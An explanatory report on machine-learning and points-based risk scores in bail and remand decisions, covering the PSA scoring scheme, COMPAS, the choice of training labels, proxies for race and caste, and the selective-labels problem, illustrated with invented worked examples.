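# Machine-learning predictions in bail and remand decisions: accuracy, the costs of error and human review

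## How courts decide on bail and remand, and where prediction models come in

Bail is the release of an accused person before trial, with or without conditions such as money or regular reporting. Remand, or pretrial detention, is holding the person in custody until trial. A court must choose between the two soon after an arrest, long before anyone has proved guilt, and it bases the choice largely on a forecast of what the person would do if released. To help with that forecast, some courts now give the judge a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely the person is to commit pretrial misconduct. This means failure to appear (missing a required court hearing, for whatever reason) or a new arrest while on release. Most of these scores come from simple arithmetic on a person's age and criminal record. Researchers have also built more elaborate models with machine learning, in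 which a program uses past cases to determine how best to combine the facts.

### The first hearing

In the United States, an arrested person usually sees a judge or magistrate within 24 hours, excluding weekends, according to the law text *Chapter 5 Pretrial Release and Pretrial Detention*. But in some counties the wait can last weeks, according to *Why People Sit in Jail for Days Before Their First Bail Hearing* by The Bail Project, a charity that pays bail for people who cannot afford it.

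Bail hearings are short. The Minnesota legal-aid site LawHelpMN tells defendants to expect five minutes or less. For *Some Observations*, Stemen and Griffin watched bail hearings in four Illinois counties in June 2022 and found that they typically lasted four to six minutes. Judges gave no reason for 49% to 88% of their decisions, depending on the county. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, judges who gave case-specific reasons most often mentioned the person's risk score or their parole or probation status. This suggests that a score can carry considerable weight when a hearing is short and the judge has little other information.

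In September 2023, Illinois abolished cash bail, narrowed the cases in which prosecutors may ask for detention, and rewrote the rules for detention hearings. Stemen and Griffin went back and found that these hearings now had median lengths of 10 to 30 minutes, and that judges always gave reasons in them. Five-minute hearings are therefore partly a result of the law, and a court thinking of buying a tool to cope with rushed hearings could also consider making them longer.

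England and Wales have different decision-makers but some of the same problems. Magistrates' courts make most bail decisions there, with either a single professional district judge or a bench of (usually) three lay magistrates, who are volunteers assisted by a legal adviser. *Remand Decision-Making in the Magistrates’ Court* (2023), a study by the law-reform charity JUSTICE, drew on observations of 742 hearings. The median remand hearing took 17 minutes. The shortest took two minutes, including two in which the judge sent the defendant to custody. Excluding cases where the prosecution accepted unconditional release, the bench mentioned no legal test in 48.4% of hearings. Defendants who appeared by video-link were 40% more likely to go to custody than others. The link may not be causal, since people whom the police already regard as dangerous may be more likely to appear that way, but no statute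 makes appearing by video-link a reason for custody. A later JUSTICE report, *Improving remand decisions in the Magistrates’ Courts*, includes a response from the head of the Magistrates' Association, who says that magistrates often decide "at pace, and with limited information". The report says that people awaiting trial make up a record 13% of the prison population.

### What the law allows

R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) explains that restrictions before trial must serve a limited purpose, which is to get the person back to court and, where the facts support it, to protect the public. A court cannot use the bail decision to punish. The US Supreme Court has called liberty before trial "the norm" and detention the "carefully limited exception", and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment* quotes those words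 as a starting point for any pretrial tool.

English law is more explicit about the grounds. Under the *Bail Act 1976*, a court may refuse bail to someone accused of an imprisonable offence if there are "substantial grounds for believing" that the person would

- fail to surrender to custody (that is, not turn up),
- commit an offence while on bail, or
- interfere with witnesses or otherwise obstruct the course of justice.

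The court can also hold people for their own protection. In weighing the listed grounds, it must consider the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the evidence, the person's character and community ties, and how they behaved on bail before. Since 2012, under the "no real prospect" test, a court should not remand a defendant who is unlikely to get a prison sentence even if convicted.

The Bail Act puts no percentage on "substantial grounds", so a judge cannot answer the legal question from a score of, say, 25% alone. The common American tools estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again, but not whether they will pressure a witness, so a judge who is worried about that has to rely on the facts of the case.

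### Between release and jail

The choice is rarely a plain yes or no. OpenJurist's *18 USC 3142* reproduces the US federal bail statute, which gives the judge four possible orders:

- release on the person's own promise to return (release on recognizance) or on an unsecured bond, where money falls due only if they break the promise;
- release on conditions;
- a short detention, so that another authority can revoke an earlier release or start deportation;
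- detention until trial.

Bail conditions in England can include a curfew, an electronic tag, or a ban on visiting a place or contacting a person. Each condition must address one of the risks in the Act.

American state courts use money bail much more than English courts do. The judge sets a sum, and the defendant either deposits it or gets a commercial bondsman to post a bond. LawHelpMN explains that Minnesota's constitution gives everyone a right to release before trial if they pay the bail or accept the conditions that the court sets. For anyone who cannot raise the money, high bail can have the same effect as a detention order. Congress passed a reform act in 1966 to stop needless detention of people "regardless of their financial status", and the U.S. Code (2024) preserves its purpose clause. States are still arguing over the issue. Harris County in Texas dropped cash bail for misdemeanors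 (minor offences) under a 2019 settlement. Nguyen (2026) reported in October, in *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*, that a ruling had upheld the policy.

Money bail also complicates the meaning of "release" in research. *Triage Score* (2026), which reports on a randomized trial of a pretrial tool, uses "release" to mean a judge's decision not to require cash bail in that proceeding. The defendant may still stay in jail, for instance because the new arrest violated the terms of release in an older case. A study's release rate (the share of defendants whom a judge or a rule releases) can therefore be higher than the share who went home.

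### A points-based score: the PSA

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a free points-based score developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures and now supported by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, as do many counties elsewhere. Its developers started with about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 US jurisdictions and looked for the factors that best predicted problems before trial. They tested many of the hundreds of available factors and kept nine, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019). The points seem to come from logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each factor a weight, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

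Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the full scoring scheme, which has a separate total for each of three outcomes. A blank cell in the table below means the factor does not count towards that outcome.

| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | | 2 | |
| Current offence is violent | | | 2 |
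| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | | | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | | 1 | |
| Prior felony conviction | | 1 | |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | | 1 (one or two), 2 (three or more) | 1 (one or two), 2 (three or more) |
| Missed hearings in past two years | 2 (one), 4 (two or more) | 1 (one), 2 (two or more) | |
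| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | 2 | |
| **Highest possible total** | **7** | **13** | **7** |

In an invented example, police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction, and one missed hearing last year. For failure to appear, he gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points. For a new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing, for a total of 7. For a new violent arrest, he gets 2 points. The scheme converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. His 4 points become a failure-to-appear score of 4, and his 7 points become a new-arrest score of 5. The violence total is converted to a yes-or-no flag, which requires at least 4 points, so he is not flagged. If he were 23, his new-arrest total would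 be 5 and his score would be 4.

Anyone can check the scores by hand, but for official use Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) requires courts to calculate them with software to avoid mistakes. The report must give the three scores separately, not as one combined number, and list the person's result on each of the nine factors.

What the judge sees next varies by place, because Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* tells each court system to write its own Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that matches scores to levels of supervision. A sample sheet from Fresno County in California pairs a failure-to-appear score of 1 and a new-arrest score of 2 with release on recognizance, and scores of 5 and 6 with pretrial services. The sheet also lists a success rate of 89% for a failure-to-appear score of 1, so about 11 in 100 people with the best possible score miss a hearing.

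The score is a prediction, and the grid ties it to a recommended action, such as money bail for one group and not for another. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* distinguishes predictions from recommendations in discussing research on Kentucky, where recommendations were introduced after the algorithms were already in use. *Promoting Success*, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's official guide to the PSA's grid, says that the grid should never include detention. If courts follow this guidance, the worst PSA scores lead to closer supervision, and a decision to jail someone has to come from the judge and state law.

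The PSA's nine factors leave out a lot that courts consider, such as the strength of the evidence and the defendant's job, housing and family ties. Judges usually have some of this information, and the PSA's promoters expect them to use it.

### Proprietary scores and machine learning

COMPAS, a commercial product of Equivant (formerly Northpointe), is harder to inspect. In a comparison table, the R Street Institute (2023) lists broad categories of inputs, including criminal history, substance use, family, employment and living situation, and notes that the company withholds the specifics as proprietary. COMPAS became famous through *Machine Bias*, in which Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) accused it of bias against Black defendants. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest its undisclosed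 formula is simple, close to an ordinary weighted sum.

The machine-learning model that comes up most in bail research is the boosted tree. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the person has missed a hearing in the past two years and, if so, whether another charge is pending. Each path ends in a group of past defendants, and the share of that group who failed becomes the prediction. One small tree is crude, so the program builds a second to correct the first one's errors, then another to correct the remaining errors, often hundreds in all, and combines them. This makes boosted trees more flexible than the PSA, in which a pending charge adds three points to everyone's new-arrest total. Boosted trees can let the same charge count heavily for a teenager and hardly at all for a man of fifty. (The PSA has one such interaction between factors, the extra point for violence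 at 20 or younger.) The drawback is that nobody can follow the calculation on paper.

In the best-known example, published in 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues trained boosted trees on 758,027 New York City cases, a figure given in the survey *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026). Among newer studies, *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) trains models to predict failure to appear in order to test ways of handling cases in which the court never released the defendant.

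These are research models, whereas most of the tools that courts use are traditional statistical scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working application of advanced machine learning in crime risk assessment, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board, which handles the release of sentenced prisoners, not bail. They suggest that opacity may have limited the technique's adoption. Machine learning may also offer less here because it gains most on rich data such as images or text, while a court record provides only a few columns about age and criminal history.

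Their review covers mainly English-language work up to 2025, so it could miss newer systems abroad. The nearest exception in late 2026 is in China, where prosecutors in Jinhua use software that reads the case file and scores a suspect on 106 indicators before they decide on arrest, according to *“小智”上岗* (2026) on the news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu).

In all these systems a person makes the decision. Under the US federal statute a "judicial officer" orders release or detention, and under the Bail Act the court decides. Some American jurisdictions let pretrial or jail staff release eligible people before the first hearing. R Street Institute favours combining that power with risk scores, but holds that a score should never be the sole basis for detention. The Bail Project's *Are Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Setting the Stage for AI Judges?* is hostile to the tools and counts more than 60 US jurisdictions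 that use one, but even it says of computers replacing judges that "it's not happening yet".

### Four ways a prediction can turn out

Suppose a tool scores 100 defendants and the court's policy recommends detaining everyone above a certain level of predicted risk. Suppose also that we know what each defendant would do if released, which is never true in practice. The numbers here are invented.

| | Would commit pretrial misconduct | Would comply | Total |
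|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged as high risk** | 12 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) | 30 |
| **Rated low risk** | 8 (false negatives) | 62 (true negatives) | 70 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A false positive is someone the tool flags or the court detains as risky, but who would have complied if released. The 18 false positives here make up more than half of everyone flagged. A false negative is someone the tool rates safe or the court releases, but who then misses a hearing or is arrested again. There are eight false negatives.

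The threshold is the level of predicted risk above which the policy recommends detention. If a lower threshold leads the tool to flag 50 people instead of 30, it might catch 16 of the 20 who would fail. False negatives would drop to four, but false positives would rise to 34. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the tool is perfect, and statistics alone cannot determine how many needless detentions a court should accept to prevent one offence.

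The base rate is the share of a group that would commit the misconduct if released, which is 20% in this table. It strongly affects how likely a flagged person is to commit the misconduct. The same tool might be used in a county where the base rate is only 10%. If it still caught the same proportion of those who would commit the misconduct and wrongly flagged the same proportion of everyone else, it would flag about 26 people in every 100, of whom six would commit the misconduct. The chance that a flagged person would do so would fall from 40% to about 23%.

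### Three separate questions

People who argue about these tools often argue about different things. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions, using the following notation. *Y* is what the defendant would actually do. The model predicts *Y* from *X*, the recorded facts such as age and prior convictions. The judge has *X* and also *U*, information missing from the database, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. The judge is also affected by ε, which is noise such as tiredness or a defendant's manner that seems telling but isn't. The judge then makes a decision, *D*, which may reflect aims besides prediction.

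1. Does the model predict well? This compares the model's prediction with *Y*.
2. Does it predict better than judges do? The judge's extra information may help or the noise may hurt, and one cannot tell which without looking.
3. What happens when judges see the prediction? This compares *D* with the score to *D* without it.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the next. The tool in the table above clearly predicts better than chance, since the 30 people it flags include 12 of the 20 who would fail, while 30 people picked at random would include about six. But a judge choosing 30 people might catch 14. And even if the tool did beat the judge, the same people would go to jail if the judge looked at the score and decided as before.

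## Choosing what the model is trained to predict

In those three questions, *Y* stands for what the defendant would actually do, but the developer has to choose how to measure it. Training a model requires thousands of past cases with recorded outcomes, so *Y* has to be something that a clerk or police officer wrote down. This recorded outcome is called the label, and training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. If the label is "new arrest", the model learns what tends to go with a new arrest, even if the court calls the result a danger score.

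Institutions collect most of their data for administration, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. The paper gives the example of widely used medical tools that predict a patient's future costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient is, because billing records are easy to get. Court records were not designed for training predictive models either. A bail court has records of missed hearings, arrests, convictions and its own past rulings, but none of these exactly measures what the law requires it to assess.

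Predicting one or two outcomes also leaves out things a judge may consider, such as the defendant's well-being or whether someone depends on the defendant for care (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*).

### Missed hearings

The law is mainly concerned with the risk that a defendant will flee. The record shows only that the defendant was absent, so someone who fled the country gets the same label as someone who missed court because a bus didn't come. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, from HRDAG, a group of data scientists who work on human rights, quotes a public defender's complaint that the tools "don't ask why someone might miss court."

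What the court should do depends on why someone might miss a hearing. Mitchell and colleagues list money for transport, childcare and text-message reminders among the ways to help people get to court. These could help someone who relies on an unreliable bus, but would do little about someone determined to flee. A judge can't tell from a score that combines the two which kind of case this is. To separate them, a developer would need courts to record why people missed hearings.

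The label can also be coarse. The Pennsylvania data in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* cover 90,732 cases and record only whether each defendant failed to appear, so they don't distinguish missing one hearing from never returning to court. About 3.8% of the defendants failed to appear, but this figure counts people in jail as having appeared, a problem discussed in the next section.

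Labels also go out of date. If a county starts sending reminders, fewer people may miss court, but a model trained on older cases will keep predicting the old rate. Liu and colleagues call such overestimates "zombie predictions", a term they take from earlier researchers.

### New arrests

Courts also consider whether the defendant will commit an offence while on release. No database records every offence, so developers train the model to predict arrests instead. Arrests are an inaccurate measure of offending because many offences never lead to an arrest and some people who are arrested are innocent.

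"Any new arrest" is also a very broad outcome. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, quote the COMPAS guide's definition of reoffending, which covers any new misdemeanor or felony within two years of the assessment. They argue that decision-makers' real concern is violence, and that someone unlikely to hurt anyone may be very likely to be arrested for drug possession. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that many tools still count drug crimes, even though this may bias their estimates. The COMPAS guide's two-year window is also a poor fit for bail, because it may run well past the trial.

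Drug arrests depend heavily on where the police look. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of US drug arrests but only an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) describes how the problem can reinforce itself. If predictive software sends more police to an area, recorded arrests can rise there with no change in crime, and those arrests may become training labels for the next model.

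An invented example shows what this does to a score. Two groups of 1,000 people are on release, and in each group 100 people (10%) commit an offence. Police patrol Group A's neighbourhoods heavily and arrest 60% of its offenders. They arrest only 30% of Group B's. Leaving wrongful arrests aside,

recorded rate = offending rate × chance that an offence leads to arrest

The arrest rate is therefore 10% × 60% = 6% for Group A and 10% × 30% = 3% for Group B. A model trained on these arrests will rate Group A as twice as risky as Group B. If the model has no other information and the detention threshold is 5%, the policy recommends detaining everyone in Group A and nobody in Group B.

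The usual test, which checks a model against cases held back from training, would miss the problem because those cases carry the same arrest labels. The predictions of 6% and 3% would look exactly right. Collecting more cases wouldn't help either. The distortion can also rank a lower-risk person above a higher-risk one. Someone in Group A with a true risk of 8% would score 4.8%, while someone in Group B with a true risk of 12% would score 3.6%.

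Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call COMPAS biased as a measure of reoffending but not as a measure of rearrest. In the COMPAS data, they find a gap of 12% to 19% in recorded reoffending between Black and white people who are otherwise similar, and they take this as a strong sign of biased arrests. They concede that this evidence isn't conclusive, but it is weaker than they suggest, because the same gap could appear if the groups differed in ways the data don't capture.

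### Violent arrests and convictions

One common remedy is to predict only arrests for violent crimes, on the theory that police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a stabbing than for cannabis possession. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this theory on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white.

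The chance that a crime led to an arrest varied widely by place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. If 10% of released defendants in each city committed one such assault, the rates recorded from arrests would be 2.6% and 5.4%. Arrest rates also varied by type of crime. Police made an arrest in roughly 70% of murders but only about a quarter of rapes, so a model trained to predict arrests for violent crime could badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders.

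White offenders were arrested in 56% of incidents and Black offenders in 42%, contrary to the usual assumption. Much of this gap arose because Black people made up 89% of the offenders in Memphis, where arrests were rare for everyone. Within each of the two cities, Black and white offenders were arrested at similar rates.

Arrest data may overstate Black defendants' risk of drug offending and understate their risk of assault. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrests also exaggerate Black people's share of violent crime. The FBI data can't fully settle this because they include only crimes known to the police, and Fogliato and colleagues cite an estimate that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Still, a developer who lowered every Black defendant's score to correct for biased policing could make some predictions worse. The right correction depends on the offence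 and the place, and nobody has the figures to calculate it.

Violent arrests are rare, so the model has few examples to learn from. A developer has to choose between predicting them and predicting a more common outcome that the court cares less about.

A conviction has a better legal standing than an arrest because it requires a guilty verdict or a guilty plea. Using convictions as the label should remove many of the wrongful arrests. But courts can convict only people whom the police have caught, so convictions still reflect the pattern of policing. In the invented example, if courts convicted half of those arrested in each group, the recorded rates would be 3% and 1.5%, and the ratio between the groups would still be two to one.

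Convictions can take months or years, so a model trained to predict them has no label yet for recent cases. HRDAG also notes that people in jail before trial face more pressure to plead guilty, whether or not they are innocent. Someone arrested while on bail may well be detained the second time, so the conviction could partly result from that detention.

### The judge's own past ruling

Research on bail prediction in India mostly uses a different target, the ruling itself. This is practical because almost every application ends in a ruling, so the label exists even for people who stayed in jail. There is also a need for such research. *IBPS* (Srivastava, Raj and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 75% of India's prisoners were awaiting trial in December 2022, and that one High Court took a median of 156 days to dispose of a bail application.

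A ruling is only a judge's prediction of what the applicant would do if released, so a model trained on rulings learns to predict judges' decisions. A model with 90% accuracy agrees with past judges 90% of the time, and if those judges were biased, agreeing with them reproduces their bias.

Kapoor, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) built *HLDC*, a collection of Hindi court documents that includes 176,849 bail rulings from district courts in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. They used simple rules to extract the decision, "granted" or "denied", from the final part of each bail document, and trained models to predict it from the facts and arguments.

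Barman, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks can achieve binary bail judgement classification*, used rulings from 20 districts in the same collection and reached 93% accuracy, compared with the earlier 82%. They first removed cases with contradictory records, such as a "dismissed" application with a bail amount of 20,000. Their test cases went through the same cleaning, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The contradictions also show that the label can fail to record even the judge's decision correctly.

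Srivastava and colleagues built the Indian Bail Prediction System (IBPS) using 150,430 judgments from five High Courts. They took a general-purpose language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and trained it further on details from these judgments, such as the accused's age, health, criminal record and alleged offences. The system predicts the ruling and writes a justification. Without the extra training, the model predicted 47% of rulings correctly. The most accurate version, which also used the text of the relevant statutes, predicted 79% correctly.

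These scores mean little without knowing how often a program would be right if it always gave the more common ruling.

| Study | Test | Accuracy | Always giving the more common ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | All districts | 82% | 62% |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Districts not used in training | 78% | 64% |
| Barman and colleagues | 20 districts, after cleaning | 93% | 57% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | High Courts | 79% | about 74% |

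The 74% "always grant" figure for IBPS assumes that its test cases resembled the full dataset, in which judges granted 76.7% of regular bail applications and 72.9% of applications for anticipatory bail (bail sought before an arrest). If so, the most accurate version beat "always grant" by only about five points, and the other trained versions, at 65% to 73%, did worse than "always grant". The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model predicts the rarer outcome poorly, was only 0.55 for the most accurate version, and no version scored above 0.58.

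Even these figures may overstate the system's performance, because its inputs come from the written judgment. A judge who has decided to refuse bail may dwell on the damaging facts when writing up the case. A model used before the hearing would not have that write-up.

A judge's decision to grant bail doesn't establish that the applicant deserved it. In *Judging by Appearances?*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested models that take in both pictures and text, giving them facts from Indian cases paired with mugshots of unrelated prisoners in Illinois. They report that the models "wrongly deny bail to deserving individuals", with high confidence in about 68% of these errors. They count a denial as wrong if the judge had granted bail, and the data don't show whether anyone returned to court.

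A decent argument for training a model to imitate judges is that it can filter out their inconsistency. Suppose judges see 100 nearly identical applications, grant 70, and refuse the other 30 because of who was sitting or how tired they were. The model's inputs don't include those factors, so it can learn only that such applications usually succeed. If it recommends the usual ruling, it recommends release for all 100. Judges do seem to be inconsistent. Kapoor and colleagues found two similar drug cases, with slightly different quantities seized, that ended in opposite rulings. They also removed judges' names from the documents, citing earlier work in which outcomes correlated with the judge's name.

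However, averaging removes only the quirks that differ from judge to judge. A prejudice that most judges share remains, and can get worse. If judges refuse 55 out of 100 applications from some group, a model that recommends the usual ruling will recommend refusing all 100. Averaging can also discard good judgment, since some of the 30 refusals in the first example may have rested on a fact that never reached the file. Testing whether the averaged rule is better than the judges requires data on what people did after release, which none of these Indian studies collected. The New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues did use such data, and a later section covers its comparison with judges.

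### Why deleting race or caste is not enough

Deleting race, caste or religion from the inputs is an incomplete safeguard because other inputs can stand in for the missing one. Such inputs are called proxies.

Kapoor and colleagues tried to replace every name in their documents with a placeholder but missed some. For *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (2023), Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues trained a decision tree on 10,000 of these cases, then swapped Hindu and Muslim names and changed nothing else. On average, the swap changed the predicted probability of refusal by 0.237. The change was 0.48 in theft cases and 0.071 in murder cases.

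The direction of the effect varied by crime. In murder cases, Hindu names more often changed a predicted refusal into a grant, while in dowry cases they more often changed a grant into a refusal. These directions may be unreliable, because judges had refused bail in 64% of the sampled cases but granted it in 62% of the full collection, and a random sample of 10,000 shouldn't differ that much by chance. The results show that a name can affect a model's prediction, but the researchers warn that they don't show bias in the courts.

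Better name removal would fix only part of this. One of the study's examples lists "Mohammad" next to the Hindi word for cow slaughter, and even without the name, the accusation might suggest the man's religion. Language models are especially good at making such inferences. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) measures how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, infers a person's caste or religion from text that hides it. In tests unrelated to bail, *FairI Tales* (2025) found that language models were consistently biased against marginalised castes such as Dalits and in favour of higher castes such as Brahmins.

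Proxies work in ordinary tables of data too. Groups A and B have recorded arrest rates of 6% and 3%. Suppose the developer removes the group variable but keeps the home district, and that 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B live in the north, while everyone else lives in the south. If the arrest rates depend only on the group, the model will predict 5.4% for northerners and 3.6% for southerners. The average prediction is then about 5.0% for Group A and 4.0% for Group B. Removing the group variable has narrowed the gap from three percentage points to about one, but adding more proxies, such as school or employer, could widen it again.

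Criminal history can act as a proxy in the same way. The PSA does not use race, but it counts pending charges, and people whom the police arrest more often tend to have more pending charges.

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* keeps race and sex among the inputs of its research models, arguing that deleting them would shift their influence to correlated inputs and make bias harder to assess. A court may have good legal reasons to keep race out of the score, but the people testing the tool still need each defendant's race to check how it treats different groups.

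## Dealing with defendants whose outcome was never seen

A developer who uses missed hearings as the label has no usable label for defendants who stayed in jail. Guards bring them to court, so they almost never miss a hearing, and nobody finds out whether they would have attended if released. Using new arrests as the label leads to the same problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this gap in court data "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

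Suppose the judges in one court decide 1,000 cases. They release 800 people, of whom 80 fail to appear, and they detain the other 200. The failure rate among released people is 10%, but the base rate for all 1,000 depends on what the 200 would have done:

base rate = (80 + number of the 200 who would have failed) ÷ 1,000

If judges detain 200 of 1,000 defendants and 80 of the 800 they release miss court, the base rate of non-appearance for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. It is 8% if all the detained defendants would have come to court, and 28% if none would have. It is 10% if they were as risky as the released defendants, and 12% if they were twice as risky. The court's records fit all of these rates equally well. Collecting ten times as many cases wouldn't narrow the range, because its width (20 percentage points) is the share of defendants whom the judges detained.

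The gap also limits what a court can learn about a tool before using it. Suppose a tool would also release 800 of the same 1,000 people, made up of 740 whom the judges released and 60 whom they detained. Of the 740, 65 failed to appear. There is no record of whether the other 60 would have appeared, so the tool's total could be anywhere from 65 to 125 failures, which could be better or much worse than the judges' 80.

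D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that when a tool and a human disagree, the outcome is known only if the tool was the stricter of the two. If the tool would release a defendant whom the judge detained, there is no outcome to check. This is a problem for courts that want a tool in order to release more people, and also for regulators. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate accuracy.

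### Facts that the judge saw and the data lack

Researchers can estimate how detained people would have behaved if released by assuming that they would have acted like released people with the same record. This works only if judges base their decisions solely on facts that are in the data.

Suppose a judge hears the cases of 100 men with identical records and learns during the hearings that 20 of them are about to leave the state. The judge detains those 20 and releases the other 80, of whom eight fail to appear. If ten of the detained men would also have failed to appear, the true rate for men with this record is 18%, but a developer who has only the records and the outcomes of the released men will estimate 10%. If the judge had instead detained 20 men for seeming sullen, perhaps only one of them would have failed to appear, and the true rate would be 9%. The developer would have the same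 data in both cases, and so can't tell whether to adjust the 10% up or down.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023) show in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that the error rate measured on released people can remain wrong however large the sample grows. Adjustment can correct it only if the developer has every fact that influenced both the release decision and the outcome, and if people of every kind had some chance of release.

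How much judges rely on unrecorded facts probably varies by court. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied misdemeanor bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, and found that small formulas based on court data could capture most of the judges' decisions. This suggests that unrecorded facts play a modest part there, at least for minor offences. But if judges exactly followed a formula under which everyone with a certain record is detained, the other requirement would not be met, because there would be no released defendants with that record to compare them with. Some inconsistency between judges is therefore useful, and Manchanda and colleagues did find cases in which judges treated similar defendants quite differently.

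### Five treatments of the same Pennsylvania cases

Developers must choose how to handle cases in which the defendant was detained, even if they simply delete them. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, by Steging and Zbiegień, compares five treatments on the same Pennsylvania cases, from January 2016 to June 2020, to see how much the choice matters. The overall failure rate of 3.8% covers both released and jailed defendants. Among those denied bail, the recorded rate is 0.01%, and these failures are typically escapes or deaths.

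Outcomes can be missing for reasons other than denial of bail. Steging and Zbiegień also count the outcome as unknown when a defendant hadn't paid the full bail, since most such people stay in jail and 99.3% of them appear. They do the same when a court revoked the bond for a reason other than a missed hearing, or when the bond ended for reasons such as a dismissal or transfer. Treating ended bonds this way is doubtful, because about 6% of the people whose bonds had ended failed to appear. That is above the average for the whole dataset and hard to explain if most of them were in jail.

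| Treatment of the unknown cases | Assumption | Legal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label | Detained people would have come to court anyway | Accepts a forced appearance as evidence of reliability |
| Count detention as failure | Detained people would all have missed court | Accepts the earlier judge's decision as evidence of risk |
| Drop the cases | Detained people are a random sample of all defendants | Leaves past judges' discretion unexamined while appearing neutral |
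| Reweight the released cases | The data contain every fact that affected release, and everyone had some chance of release | Trusts a statistical estimate to fill a gap left by the legal process |
| Copy from similar released cases | The measure of similarity is a valid one | Trusts statistics in the same way, and gives the person an outcome that never happened |

Reweighting counts some released people as more than one person. If the court released only a quarter of the people with a certain record, each released person counts as four, representing themselves and three people in jail. Copying gives each detained person a label based on the 52 most similar people whose outcomes are known.

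In the invented court with 1,000 cases, the base rate could range from 8%, if the recorded labels are kept, to 28%, if detention is counted as failure. Steging and Zbiegień consider both methods questionable for prediction but suggest using them as lower and upper limits to see how far a model's output depends on the unknown cases. Keeping the recorded labels is especially odd because it trains the model to classify the people judges considered most dangerous as the most reliable.

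They don't say which treatment the law should prefer, but they object that the statistical ones give a defendant no good way to contest an invented label. A defendant wrongly listed as absent on 3 May can produce a record of having been there, but no record can show what a defendant would have done if a judge had released them.

For the experiment, they set aside 18,147 cases for testing and trained three kinds of model on the rest: logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and boosted trees. Failures to appear were rare, so they built 25 training sets, each half failures and half appearances, and averaged the results. They left the magistrate, the date and everything about the bail decision out of the models' inputs.

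How the unknown cases were treated changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. Keeping the recorded label, counting detention as failure and copying a label from similar cases each produced a clearly different spread of predicted risks. The treatments also changed which facts the boosted trees relied on. The main offence and the type of attorney were always among the top three, but only nine of the 21 facts that made the top 15 under at least one treatment did so under all five.

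Reweighting gave almost the same predictions as dropping the cases. The weights come only from recorded facts, so they can't correct for anything the judge saw that wasn't recorded. The similar predictions are therefore not evidence that the detained people resembled the released ones.

None of the models predicted well. The study measured the correlation between their predictions and the outcomes, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. Where the outcome was known, the scores ranged from 9.8 to 11.5. For example, if 40 of 1,000 released people failed to appear, a model that flagged 26 of them, along with 355 of the 960 who came to court, would score about 11. Even a moderately useful model scores low on this scale when failures are so rare, but the model in this example would still be wrong about 93% of the people it flagged.

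The scores also give a developer little help in choosing a treatment. Counting detention as failure came last for all three kinds of model (according to the paper's text, keeping the recorded label did worst, but its results show otherwise), but the gap between best and worst was never more than about 1.6 points. On the unknown cases the scores were between 0.2 and 2.8, which means very little because the recorded labels for those cases are in doubt. So two models can do about equally well on the cases anyone can check and still give the same defendant different risks. A court considering a tool should ask which treatment the developer used and how the scores change under the two extreme treatments.

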